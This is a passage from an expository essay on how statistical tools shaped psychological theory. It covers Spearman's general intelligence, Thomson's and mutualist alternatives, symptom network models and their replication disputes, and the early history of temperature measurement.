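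At a preparatory school, Spearman collected examination results, a ranking of musical talent and the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could hear. Classics correlated .78 with English, .70 with mathematics, .66 with pitch and .63 with music. French correlated .67, .67, .65 and .57 with the same four measures. The ratio of the classics correlation to the French one is fairly close to constant, ranging from 1.02 to 1.16.

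Spearman also knew that imprecise measurement makes correlations look smaller than they are. To correct for this, he divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. If both groups are imprecise measurements of one thing, the result should be 1. His two hearing measures correlated .40 with each other, the four school subjects correlated .71 on average with one another, and the hearing measures correlated .56 on average with the school subjects. The corrected correlation was therefore .56 / √(.40 × .71), or about 1. He concluded that "there really exists a something" that one may provisionally call general intelligence, and that whatever the senses have in common is the same thing.

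To check this reasoning, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. His formula correctly showed, from the bands they hit, that they had aimed at the same series. He remarked that a measurement is a "shot" at a real value, and he regarded examinations as "independently obtained estimates of the one great common Intellective Function". He was applying the astronomers' theory of errors to school subjects, as Quetelet had applied it to soldiers. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a history sympathetic to Spearman, likewise traces factor analysis to his attempt to correct for measurement error.

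The theory-first reading is right about the idea of general intelligence, but the idea that every test is an imprecise reading of one quantity plausibly came from the tool. Spearman knew that his two shooters had a common target because he had chosen it, but he had no such grounds for assuming that tests of French and pitch discrimination measured the same thing. In 1904 he declined to say what the common function was, or even whether it was mental, and only later proposed a kind of mental energy.

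### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. He represented each of ten tests by the total of a different set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. The correlation between two tests is then the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One test used 20 dice and another 21, and they shared 5, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or .244.

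The resulting table of correlations differed from a perfect one-factor table by only .016 on average. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand people to tell the two tables apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for 36 imaginary boys, and the marks passed Spearman's full test for a general factor.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that if it could pass the test, the test couldn't prove that a general factor exists. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

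In later work he left the overlaps to chance. The mind now had a large number N of small independent abilities, which he called bonds, and each test drew on a random share of them. Tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ have p₁p₂N bonds in common on average, so their expected correlation is

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

If each of the same four tests draws at random on 36% of 1,000 bonds, each uses about 360 and any two share about 130. The correlation between any two tests is therefore about 130/360, or .36, and factor analysis of the scores will again produce a single factor with loadings of .6. Yet only about 17 of the 1,000 bonds will enter all four tests, and that number would fall towards zero as more tests were added.

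A good fit therefore cannot establish that *g* exists as a single ability. In *Measuring mental capacity*, the statistician David Bartholomew and colleagues also found modern versions of both models "statistically indistinguishable", although the two imply very different things about the brain.

Tredoux thinks that Thomson merely divided *g* into pieces. Each bond can help with any test, so a person with more or better bonds has more general ability, and Thomson has assumed many small *g*s to avoid assuming one large one. This is fair about a person's total score. But Thomson's model and the single-*g* model still have different implications for what a brain scientist should look for, and for what would happen if someone damaged or improved one small part.

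Some of the evidence against Thomson's account doesn't depend on how well a one-factor model fits. Eysenck (1987) pointed out that, on this account, a test's loading on *g* should depend on how many bonds it uses. Yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task, but they correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one specific skill, whereas Thomson's model suggests that it should weaken many.

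### Thurstone, Guilford and the number of abilities

When tests fall into clusters, one factor isn't enough, and the analyst has to choose how to describe the rest. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate .58, two spatial tests also correlate .58, and each verbal test correlates .40 with each spatial one. With two independent factors, a correlation is the sum of two products of loadings. Both of these solutions work:

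| | General factor | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Each spatial test | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |

In the left-hand solution, the correlation between two verbal tests is .70² + .30² = .58, and between a verbal and a spatial test it is .70² − .30² = .40. The right-hand solution gives the same correlations, apart from rounding, so researchers can't use the data to choose between the two. Geometrically, the right-hand solution is the left-hand one with its axes turned by 45 degrees, which is why psychologists call this step rotation.

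L. L. Thurstone looked for a rotation of the factors in which each test depends on as few of them as possible. This rule leaves little room for a general factor that influences every test. In 1938 he published an analysis of 56 tests and reported about seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory.

In the preface to *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, J. P. Guilford (1967) wrote that earlier general theories of intelligence had started from "the right kind of source", namely findings from factor analysis, which was then in routine use. His own theory had places for 120 abilities, and it changed the data because his group wrote new tests to fill the empty places.

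Spearman arrived at one main ability, Thurstone at about seven and Guilford at 120, all using the same family of methods, so factor analysis did not dictate the number. But it encouraged all three to think of intelligence as a set of quantities that people have more or less of and that add up to a score. Simon's programs solve a problem one step after another and contain no such quantities.

### Whether *g* is a thing

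In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He argued that positive correlations don't show what causes them, and that Thurstone had made *g* disappear just by rotating the axes.

The argument from rotation is the weaker of the two. Thurstone later allowed his primary abilities to correlate, and they correlate positively, so a second factor analysis of the abilities themselves produces a general factor again. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed several hundred datasets and arranged the results in three levels, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge above them, and *g* at the top. Gould was right that rotation can hide a general factor, but it doesn't remove the correlations that produced the factor.

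Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g*, also cited evidence from outside the tests. Scores on *g* predict education, income and health. They correlate with brain size, at about .4 in adults according to Tredoux, and genes account for roughly half of the differences in scores between people.

All this shows that *g* is a useful measure of something real, but not that it is a single cause. Thomson compared factors to a cost-of-living index, which can predict strikes and elections even though no single price determines it. The heritability of *g* doesn't establish a single cause either, because a sum of many heritable abilities will also be heritable. PsyPost's *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable independent of general intelligence* describes a meta-analysis of 77 twin publications that found that specific abilities have genetic influences of their own.

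A better genetic test examines how genes affect the scores. If *g* is a cause of the scores, which psychologists call a reflective model, genes should influence the tests through it. If *g* only summarises the scores, which they call a formative model, genes should act on the separate abilities. Twin studies comparing the two models have mostly favoured the reflective one, which is harder for Gould's side to explain than heritability alone. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Just 1 g"?*, argue for a mixture, with a common cause mainly behind reasoning and a summary mainly of acquired knowledge. In the genetic data they analysed, the formative general factor was weak but detectable.

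### Abilities that help one another

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they share parts. Abilities could also correlate because they help one another to grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, introduced this idea, called mutualism, with an example from ecology. If a biologist surveyed many lakes and found that those with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plant, a factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. The biologist would not look for a single underlying cause, comparable to mental energy, because plants, fish and water affect one another.

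A good memory similarly helps a child to learn strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. In the model each ability x grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ is its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and rearranging gives

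xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

A person's final level in each ability is that ability's own limit plus what the other abilities contributed. This gives a third way to produce the four tests' correlations. If the four limits are unrelated across people and equally variable, and each ability gains one eighth of the level of each of the other three, the final abilities will all correlate .36, with apparent loadings of .6. These correlations arise without a general ability and without the tests sharing any parts.

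Correlations measured at one point in time can't distinguish between the three accounts, but repeated measurements might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning with visual patterns, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A model with both influences fitted far better than a model with *g*. Kievit and colleagues later found similar effects in children aged six to eight. But *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills is correlated, but not coupled* (Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2022) found that infants' language and fine motor skills improved together without either influencing the other.

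A common cause could also produce the positive results. Two teenagers might have the same reasoning score, though one has a much larger vocabulary. If the two abilities have a common cause, the one with the larger vocabulary is probably the better reasoner and scored below her usual level on the reasoning test. Her reasoning score will tend to rise at the next test, and it will look as though her vocabulary had helped.

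In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) raise this kind of objection to Kievit's study and a newer one by Ren and colleagues, who had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times. Sorjonen's group simulated data with the same correlations as Ren's and fitted five models. One suggested that learning ability boosts later reasoning, two reversed the time order and implied the opposite, one showed no effect, and one included no direct influences. All five fitted the data excellently. Following people over time was supposed to settle what a single set of correlations couldn't, but here it ran into the same difficulty.

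The *g* account also has trouble explaining development. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed children aged 6 to 13 through three yearly tests. The pattern of differences between children was very stable, but the children who improved broadly in one year were not the ones who did so in the next. If growth in *g* drove all the abilities, one would expect more continuity in who improved. The finding does not directly support mutualism, though, because a pattern of mutual help among abilities found across a group may not describe any particular child.

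### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory of 2016 is closer to Thomson's. Its overlapping parts are mental processes already studied in the laboratory, especially the executive processes that direct attention and keep a goal in mind. Many tests need some of these, and each also needs more specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that there is no general ability because no single process enters every item of every test.

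The theory differs from Thomson's in how the parts combine. Thomson adds up his dice, so a high number on one makes up for a low number on another. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another. Someone who loses track of the goal will fail a puzzle however well she handles shapes. Executive processes act as bottlenecks for many tests at once, which is why scores on those tests correlate.

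Researchers simulated test scores on these assumptions, with no general ability, and found that a standard model with *g* at the top could fit them. This repeats Thomson's result, and it doesn't show that people's minds work this way. An experiment is more informative because it can interfere with one process and leave others alone. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people solved difficult visual puzzles while doing a second task. Their scores fell when the second task occupied executive control, but not when it only occupied short-term storage for words or images.

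This fits process overlap theory, but it is also compatible with *g*. If a few executive processes limit performance on most tests, those processes could be what *g* consists of. At least one *g* theorist welcomed process overlap theory, in the 2016 commentary *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*. To distinguish the two theories, an experimenter would have to show that different tests depend on different executive processes and that no single process matters for all of them.

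### The Big Five

Gigerenzer's main cases come from later cognitive psychology and do not include *g*. He suggests in one sentence of his 2019 article, however, that factor analysis inspired psychologists to think of personality in terms of factors such as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers found these five factors by asking people to rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives and analysing the ratings.

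The example suits his heuristic better than Spearman's *g* does. Factor analysis was a routine tool by the time the five factors appeared, and no earlier theory of personality had predicted five. But the idea of lasting traits is ancient, and researchers chose the adjectives on the separate assumption that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter most. Factor analysis supplied the number of traits and their boundaries.

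Psychologists disagree about what the factors are. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa regard them as basic, biologically based tendencies that cause behavior. Lewis Goldberg, who named the Big Five, treated them as a description of how people differ and left the causes open. Goldberg's view is safer because the ratings would correlate whether or not the factors cause behavior. For example, a woman who enjoys company goes to more parties, makes friends there, and comes to enjoy company more. Her answers about parties, friends and company will agree even if no underlying trait of extraversion produced them. Some psychologists now make the same argument about the symptoms of depression.

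## Network models of mental disorder, and the case for building theory first

Someone who sleeps badly will be tired the next day, and tired people find it hard to concentrate. Poor sleep, fatigue and poor concentration are all official symptoms of depression. Since 2008 a group of psychologists around Denny Borsboom at the University of Amsterdam have argued that such symptoms may cause one another, with no underlying illness. They look for the connections with a statistical tool that draws the symptoms as a network. When some of them later tried the tool on a simulated disorder whose causes they knew, the results were often misleading, and they concluded that psychologists should build theories first.

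### Symptoms without a disease

A lung tumour can cause chest pain, shortness of breath and coughing up blood. If doctors destroy the tumour, the symptoms go away. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, points out that psychiatrists have looked for similar causes of mental disorders and, with few exceptions, have not found them. He thinks this is because such causes don't exist. In one of his examples, a man who believes that other people can read his mind becomes suspicious and avoids them. Nobody can then correct his belief, and it gets stronger.

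Loops like this could explain why a disorder outlasts the event that set it off. A woman whose husband dies may sleep badly, lose interest in things and blame herself. These symptoms will fade in time, as they do in normal grief, if they affect one another only weakly, but strong effects can keep them going for years. Physicists call it hysteresis when a system stays in its new state after the cause of the change has gone. Borsboom defines a mental disorder as the state in which a strongly connected network gets stuck. This definition doesn't require the latent variable that a factor analyst would use to explain the symptoms.

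### Partial correlations

If two symptoms affect each other directly, they should still go together among people who are alike in all their other symptoms. Psychologists check this with partial correlations. For three symptoms, the partial correlation of the first two is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)].

Suppose a survey gives the correlations in the first column of this table.

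| | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep and fatigue | .60 | .54 |
| Fatigue and poor concentration | .50 | .42 |
| Poor sleep and poor concentration | .30 | .00 |

For sleep and concentration, the top of the formula is .30 − .60 × .50 = 0. The network therefore has lines from sleep to fatigue and from fatigue to concentration, but none from sleep to concentration. With more symptoms, the program controls for all the others at once and usually applies a penalty that sets the weakest links to zero.

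The numbers would be the same whether bad sleep caused fatigue and fatigue caused poor concentration, the causes ran in the opposite direction, or fatigue caused both of the others. Controlling for a third symptom can also create a link between two unrelated ones. If worry and back pain are unrelated, and each correlates .50 with poor sleep because each causes it, their partial correlation controlling for poor sleep is −.33. The network would then include a line suggesting that worry relieves back pain.

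A network does not rule out a common cause either. If a single ability causes all the correlations of .36 among the four tests in the previous section, the program will still draw a link of about .21 between each of the six pairs of tests.

### Whether the theory or the software came first

The basic idea of the network approach is older than the software for drawing the networks. The review *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (2017) dates the approach's conceptual foundations to 2008 and its empirical foundations to 2010. That year, Angélique Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues published *Comorbidity: A network perspective*, which treated the symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety as one network. *The qgraph package for network visualizations of psychometric data in R* (Epskamp, Cramer and colleagues, 2011) presented an early version of a program for drawing such networks, and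 the article introducing the program, *qgraph*, followed in 2012.

Other routes also led to the idea. The mutualism model of intelligence, in which abilities help one another grow, came from the same department in 2006. Borsboom notes that when clinicians are asked how symptoms hang together, they spontaneously describe causal connections, without needing a statistics program. *The Small World of Psychopathology*, published by Borsboom's group in 2011, built a network from the overlap of symptoms in the diagnostic manual and used it to simulate people. About 12% of the simulated people had depression and 2% had generalized anxiety, compared with roughly 10% and 3% in reality.

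The tool did not simply turn into a theory, but it had time to influence the version Borsboom wrote down in 2017. He wrote then that nobody had yet fully worked out the approach as a theory, and researchers had already been estimating networks for seven years. One of his principles is that the parts of the network correspond to the symptoms in the diagnostic manuals. He calls this assumption "less straightforward" than his first, but it is convenient for researchers who use questionnaires, because the items can serve as the network's nodes. The tool probably had more influence on the habit of looking for the most "central" symptom, because analysts of social networks had long calculated centrality for people.

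Hysteresis, on the other hand, came from simulations by Cramer. It can't have come from partial correlations, which include no information about time. Her group's 2016 theory of depression used a version of the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets and psychologists also use to estimate networks from yes-or-no answers. This dual use is the closest example here of Gigerenzer's heuristic, though the model was hardly a routine tool in psychology, since a method for estimating it from symptom data had appeared only in 2014.

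Borsboom also uses the tool as evidence. One of his reasons for thinking that symptoms affect one another directly is that many pairs remain associated after researchers control for all other symptoms. He describes this evidence as indirect. As the example of the four tests shows, we would also expect such associations if the symptoms had a common cause. Nickles's warning therefore applies here, because the theory and the method may support each other whether or not the theory is true.

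*Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism* describes a more direct comparison, using data from a Zurich project that followed children as they grew up. A model in which problems influence one another fitted better than a model with one common cause, but neither fitted well by the usual standards.

### The dispute over replication

If networks reveal causes, two similar groups of people should produce similar networks. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms from two national surveys, of 9,282 and 8,841 people. Networks of ordinary correlations were stable, but three kinds of network that control for other symptoms were not. Across the six networks of these three kinds, only 13% to 21% of the links were consistent, and 44% of the symptoms ranked as the "most influential"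 on at least one measure.

Borsboom and colleagues replied in *False alarm?* (2017) that they had applied the same methods to the same data and found that every kind of network replicated very well. They said that Forbes's group had estimated one kind incorrectly and had ignored how the interviews worked. Interviewers skipped many questions if a person didn't report certain symptoms first, which distorts the correlations among the skipped symptoms. The reply also objected to expecting different kinds of network to agree. This objection weakens the figure of 13% to 21%, because a link counted only if it appeared with different methods as well as in different surveys. But researchers had offered all these networks as clues to the same causes, so disagreement among the networks is a problem for anyone who reads them that way.

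A second round of the debate used data from 403 people who reported 16 symptoms twice, a week apart. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2021, first published online in 2019) again found problems in *Quantifying the reliability and replicability of psychopathology network characteristics*. Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020) answered in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* that Forbes and colleagues had treated chance differences as real and used a type of correlation that is unreliable for such data. With that type, 70.5% of the links in the first network reappeared with the same sign a week later, compared with 81.3% with a better type.

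Even 81.3% is less impressive than it sounds. Sixteen symptoms have 120 possible links, and the second network contained 78 of them. If the program had placed those 78 at random, about 65% of the first network's links would have reappeared, though not necessarily with the same sign. Fried and colleagues say it is unclear whether 75% would be a good or bad result, since they knew of no simulations showing how many links should reappear when the true network is the same.

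Both sides have reason to distrust rankings of symptoms. In *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, Fried simulated data for 500 people from a network of eight variables with equally strong links. In the network he estimated from their data, one link looked strongest and one variable looked most central. The problem persists. *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy*, from November 2026, reports that the stronger links were stable in patients treated for social anxiety, but that the stability score for the ranking of symptoms fell from .36 before treatment to .05 or less afterwards. This score is roughly the share of patients one could leave out without changing the order much.

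The broadest check so far is *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026), which covers 294 networks from 126 studies and concludes that a large proportion of published findings rest on weak evidence. *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* (2026) examines networks that follow symptoms over time. It reports that how well a group's network applied to individual members depended heavily on how readily the software was set to drop weak links.

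A network could also be useful even if it doesn't show what causes what. In *A data re-analysis confirms the value of symptom networks*, Schumacher, Kriston and colleagues (2026) defend symptom networks as a way to predict how well psychotherapy will work.

### The simulated panic disorder

Replication can't show whether the links in a network are causes, because a misleading network may replicate perfectly. Finding out requires a disorder whose causes are already known. Haslbeck, Oisín Ryan, Donald Robinaugh, Lourens Waldorp and Borsboom built a computer model of such a disorder in *Modeling Psychopathology* (2020).

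They used a theory of panic attacks that goes back to the psychologist David Clark. A person notices a racing heart, takes it for a sign of danger, becomes more frightened, and so makes the heart race faster. Robinaugh and colleagues had turned this into equations. The one for arousal is

dA/dt = α(νT − A),

where A is arousal, T is perceived threat, ν is the strength of the effect and α is its speed. If T is .8 and ν is .5, arousal moves towards .4, rising if it is below that level and falling if it is above. Other equations describe fleeing, avoiding risky situations, and the belief that bodily arousal is dangerous. If arousal has a strong enough effect on perceived threat, the two drive each other upwards and the simulated person has a panic attack.

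The group simulated 1,000 people minute by minute for four weeks. They then reduced the data to what a psychologist might collect and fitted three common models:

- A vector autoregressive (VAR) model predicts each variable from all the variables at the previous measurement. They applied it to the person with the most attacks, 16 in all, using averages over 90-minute periods.
- A network of partial correlations used each person's averages over the four weeks.
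- An Ising model used the same averages, split into high and low.

Finally, they interpreted the results as many researchers do, taking a positive link to mean that one thing increases another and a negative link to mean that it reduces it. They concentrated on two parts of the theory: the loop between arousal and threat, and how believing that arousal is dangerous affects avoidance.

| | Simulated truth | VAR model | Partial correlations | Ising model |
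|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of arousal on threat | Increases it | Increases it | Positive link | Very weak positive link |
| Effect of threat on arousal | Increases it | Reduces it | Same link, no direction | Same link, no direction |
| Effect of the belief on avoidance | Increases it | Increases it weakly | Weak negative link | Strong positive link |

The Ising model looks best in the table, but elsewhere it had strong links between parts of the system that don't affect each other directly, and it reversed the sign of several real effects. All three models got something right, but a researcher who didn't already know how the system worked couldn't tell which links to believe.

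The VAR model seems to show that threat lowers arousal because arousal drops below its usual level for a while after a panic attack. When a 90-minute period includes an attack, its average threat is high and the next period's average arousal is low. The model correctly describes this pattern in the averages, but a researcher who concludes from it that fear calms people down is wrong.

The problem therefore lies partly in the measurements, and more frequent ones might have revealed the surge. But better data would not solve every problem, because the models leave out things that the theory needs. A VAR model always returns to a single resting state, so it can't represent a person who might settle into either health or disorder, a possibility central to Borsboom's theory. An Ising model can have two such states, but its links are equally strong in both directions. Neither model can represent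 effects that work at different speeds. Haslbeck's group concluded that such models can't serve as theories of mental disorders, and that simple rules for inferring causes from them are unreliable.

The test covered only one simulated disorder, and Clark's theory may be wrong about real panic. Methods with stricter assumptions do recover causes in some simpler systems. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have discovered from a network alone how symptoms cause one another.

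### Working from the theory to the data

Haslbeck's group proposed using the same models to check and revise theories. It is hard to work back from a network to its causes, but easy to simulate a theory and see what network it would produce. A researcher can then compare that network with the one from real data and change the theory where they differ. In the journal version, *Modeling Psychopathology*, Haslbeck, Ryan and colleagues (2021) call this abductive formal theory construction, where abduction means reasoning to the best explanation.

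They compared the simulation with survey data on 11,367 people in the United States. In the simulation, everyone who had repeated panic attacks also developed lasting worry about them and began to avoid things. In the survey, 2.6% of people had repeated attacks without lasting worry, and only 1.1% had both attacks and worry. Nobody had lasting worry without avoidance. The theory therefore needs to allow for people who have repeated panic attacks without lasting worry about them. The published account of the panic model, *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders*, also lists gaps in the evidence that were found when its equations required information nobody had collected.

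This work is part of a wider campaign to put theory first. In *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (2021), Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues renewed Paul Meehl's complaint, made more than forty years earlier, that psychologists' theories rarely build on one another. Many reformers had responded to failed replications by asking for better statistics. The theory-first reformers replied that a well-run test is of little use if the theory behind it makes no definite prediction.

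Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio argued in *Theory before the test* (2021) that psychologists have spent too long collecting effects, such as a delay in naming the colour of a word, and should instead explain capacities, such as the ability to understand a sentence. A theorist first describes the capacity as a function, stating what goes in and what comes out. She then checks whether a real mind could compute it, and only theories that survive checks like this deserve a test. For example, a theory might say that people choose the best guest list by comparing all the possible ones. With 40 acquaintances there are about a trillion lists, too many for a mind to compare, so the theory fails before anyone runs an experiment.

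Borsboom, Han van der Maas and colleagues set out a more general recipe in *Theory Construction Methodology* (2021). They illustrate it with the mutualism model:

1. Choose the phenomenon to explain. Here it is the positive correlations among mental tests.
2. Propose a rough explanation, such as that abilities help one another to grow.
3. Turn it into a formal model, in this case a set of growth equations.
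4. Check whether the model really produces the phenomenon.
5. Judge the theory as a whole, including whether it is plausible and no more complicated than it needs to be.

The first step already requires measurement and statistics, because nobody would know that mental tests correlate positively without tests and a way to calculate correlations. Haslbeck's group also begin by establishing the phenomenon, and grant that researchers need statistical models to do so. These writers want theory to come before testing hypotheses and drawing causal conclusions, but they don't claim that it comes before all measurement.

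### Sound concepts and measures

Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann think the reformers underestimate how hard their task is. In *The theory crisis in psychology* (2021), they argue that psychologists have few well-established phenomena to constrain a theory, are often unsure what their questionnaires measure, and can rarely change one mental state without changing others. Therapy aimed at reducing a patient's worry, for example, will probably also improve her mood and sleep, so it is hard to say what caused what. Writing equations solves none of these problems, and precise-looking numbers may make them harder to notice.

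Anne Scheel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why hypothesis testers should spend less time testing hypotheses* (2021). They want researchers to spend more time defining concepts, developing valid measures and finding out under what conditions an effect occurs. Much of this is descriptive work, which journals tend to undervalue.

The panic study partly supports these critics. Haslbeck's group blamed the theory for the mismatch with the survey but acknowledged that the measurements could be at fault. The survey asked people to recall attacks from their whole lives, whereas the simulation covered a month, and people may forget their worries more easily than what they avoided. If so, the group would be revising the theory when the problem was in the measurements. They reply that a formal model at least forces researchers to state how they think the questionnaire answers arise.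 This is useful because mistakes are easier to find in assumptions that have been written down, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions are true.

The 2026 tutorial *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology* recommends formal models as a way out of the crisis and cites Eronen and Bringmann for the opposite view.

### Gigerenzer on substitutes for theory

Gigerenzer made the theory-first reformers' complaint long before most of them did. In *Surrogates for Theories* (1998), he describes spending a day and a night in a library reading psychology journals from the 1920s and 1930s. Many of the methods were better than those of his own time, yet almost all of the work had been forgotten. He thought this was because most of the researchers had collected data without a theory.

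Gigerenzer also listed what psychologists offer instead of theories. Some give a one-word explanation, such as "similarity", without saying how it works. Some restate the behaviour in other words, like the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Others sort everything into vague pairs of opposites, or fit a flexible model to the results afterwards. Gigerenzer connected these habits with the routine use of significance tests, which let a researcher reject the hypothesis of no difference without saying how large a difference her own theory predicts.

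By this standard, a symptom network is a substitute for a theory if the research stops there. A network of 16 symptoms has up to 120 adjustable links, and the method provides no basis for predicting which of them should exist.

This complaint is consistent with the claim that tools inspire theories, because Gigerenzer is complaining about how seldom they do. Thousands of psychologists used statistical tests every week, but very few went on, as Tanner did, to build a theory from one and derive predictions that could have failed.

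The two programmes can be combined. The second step of Borsboom's procedure requires a rough explanation, which none of the other steps supplies, and researchers could look for one in a familiar tool. Gigerenzer disagrees only with reformers who would insist that theory always comes first.

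## Temperature: can anything be measured before there is a theory of it?

Thomas Kuhn's 1961 essay "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" is the best-known argument that theory has to come before measurement in physics. Temperature is a hard case for this argument because people used thermometers for more than two centuries before anyone had a theory of heat that physicists still accept.

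### Kuhn's argument

Kuhn concluded that fruitful measurement in the physical sciences ordinarily requires "a quite highly developed body of theory" (quoted in McCarty 2003, *a philosophy of tools?*). Without a theory, a scientist doesn't know which quantities to measure, what numbers to expect or which disagreements matter. Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* quotes Kuhn's stronger remark that scientists often can't get numbers that agree with a theory until they know "what numbers they should be making nature yield".

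Kuhn gives an example from chemistry in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Before the early 1800s, chemists would report, for instance, that the two oxides of carbon contained 56% and 72% oxygen by weight, figures that show no obvious pattern. John Dalton then proposed that every element consists of identical atoms, which combine in small whole numbers. His theory gave chemists a reason to ask how much oxygen combines with a fixed weight of carbon. The answers are 56/44, or about 1.3, and 72/28, or about 2.6. The second is twice the first, as it should be if one gas has one oxygen atom for each carbon atom and the other has two.

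Other results didn't fit Dalton's theory, which requires a ratio of 2 to 1 for the two oxides of copper. Joseph Proust, an excellent analyst, had found 1.47 to 1. Chemists spent most of a generation improving their analyses until the numbers agreed, and ended up with different percentages for well-known compounds. They had been able to weigh things without a theory of atoms, but without one they wouldn't have known that Proust's ratio needed correcting.

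Kuhn wrote that exact comparisons between numbers and theory come late in the development of a science, so a historian who looks only at those will wrongly think that theory was ahead of experiment all along. Much early experimentation is qualitative, and he thought historians who included it would find "vastly more symmetry and continuity" between theory and experiment.

### The circle in the thermometer

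The philosopher of science Hasok Chang wrote the standard account of how temperature became measurable, *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of his tables. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) describes the problem as working out what people had to stabilise before they could put a number on how hot something was.

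Early thermometers had no common scale. According to the NYU notes, Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. The remedy was a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But it seems that nobody could check that water always boils at the same temperature without a working thermometer.

Chang's answer begins with the senses. Anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice. The level in a thermoscope, a tube of air or liquid without a numbered scale, rises when things feel hotter, so people had some reason to trust it. They could then use it to correct their senses. If someone takes one hand out of hot water and the other out of ice water and puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope shows a single level. The thermoscope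 also shows roughly the same level whenever water boils, but the boiling point turned out to vary. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc shook the dissolved air out of some water and heated it to about 112°C before it boiled. Instrument makers later switched to the steam above the water, which had a steadier temperature.

Two fixed points still don't make a scale. Suppose a maker marks 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water, and divides the space between into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids in them then disagree everywhere except at the ends:

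| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which is what she needs the thermometer to measure. In general, she infers a quantity X that she can't observe from a quantity Y that she can, using a law X = f(Y). She can't test the law without values of X from another source. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

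An investigator could avoid the problem by defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads. Many were unwilling to do this because they thought temperature was a real quantity that a thermometer could measure inaccurately.

### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc tried to get true temperatures by calculation. If someone mixes a weight m₁ of water at temperature T₁ with a weight m₂ at T₂, and no heat escapes, the mixture should have the temperature

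(m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

On his scale, which had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, a mixture of equal parts boiling and ice-cold water should read 40, and one part boiling to three parts ice-cold should read 20. In the results he published in 1772, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 at a calculated 40 and 18.9 at a calculated 20, and it was never more than 1.4 degrees out. Other liquids were less accurate. At a calculated 40, olive oil read 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He wrote that nature had certainly given us mercury "for making thermometers".

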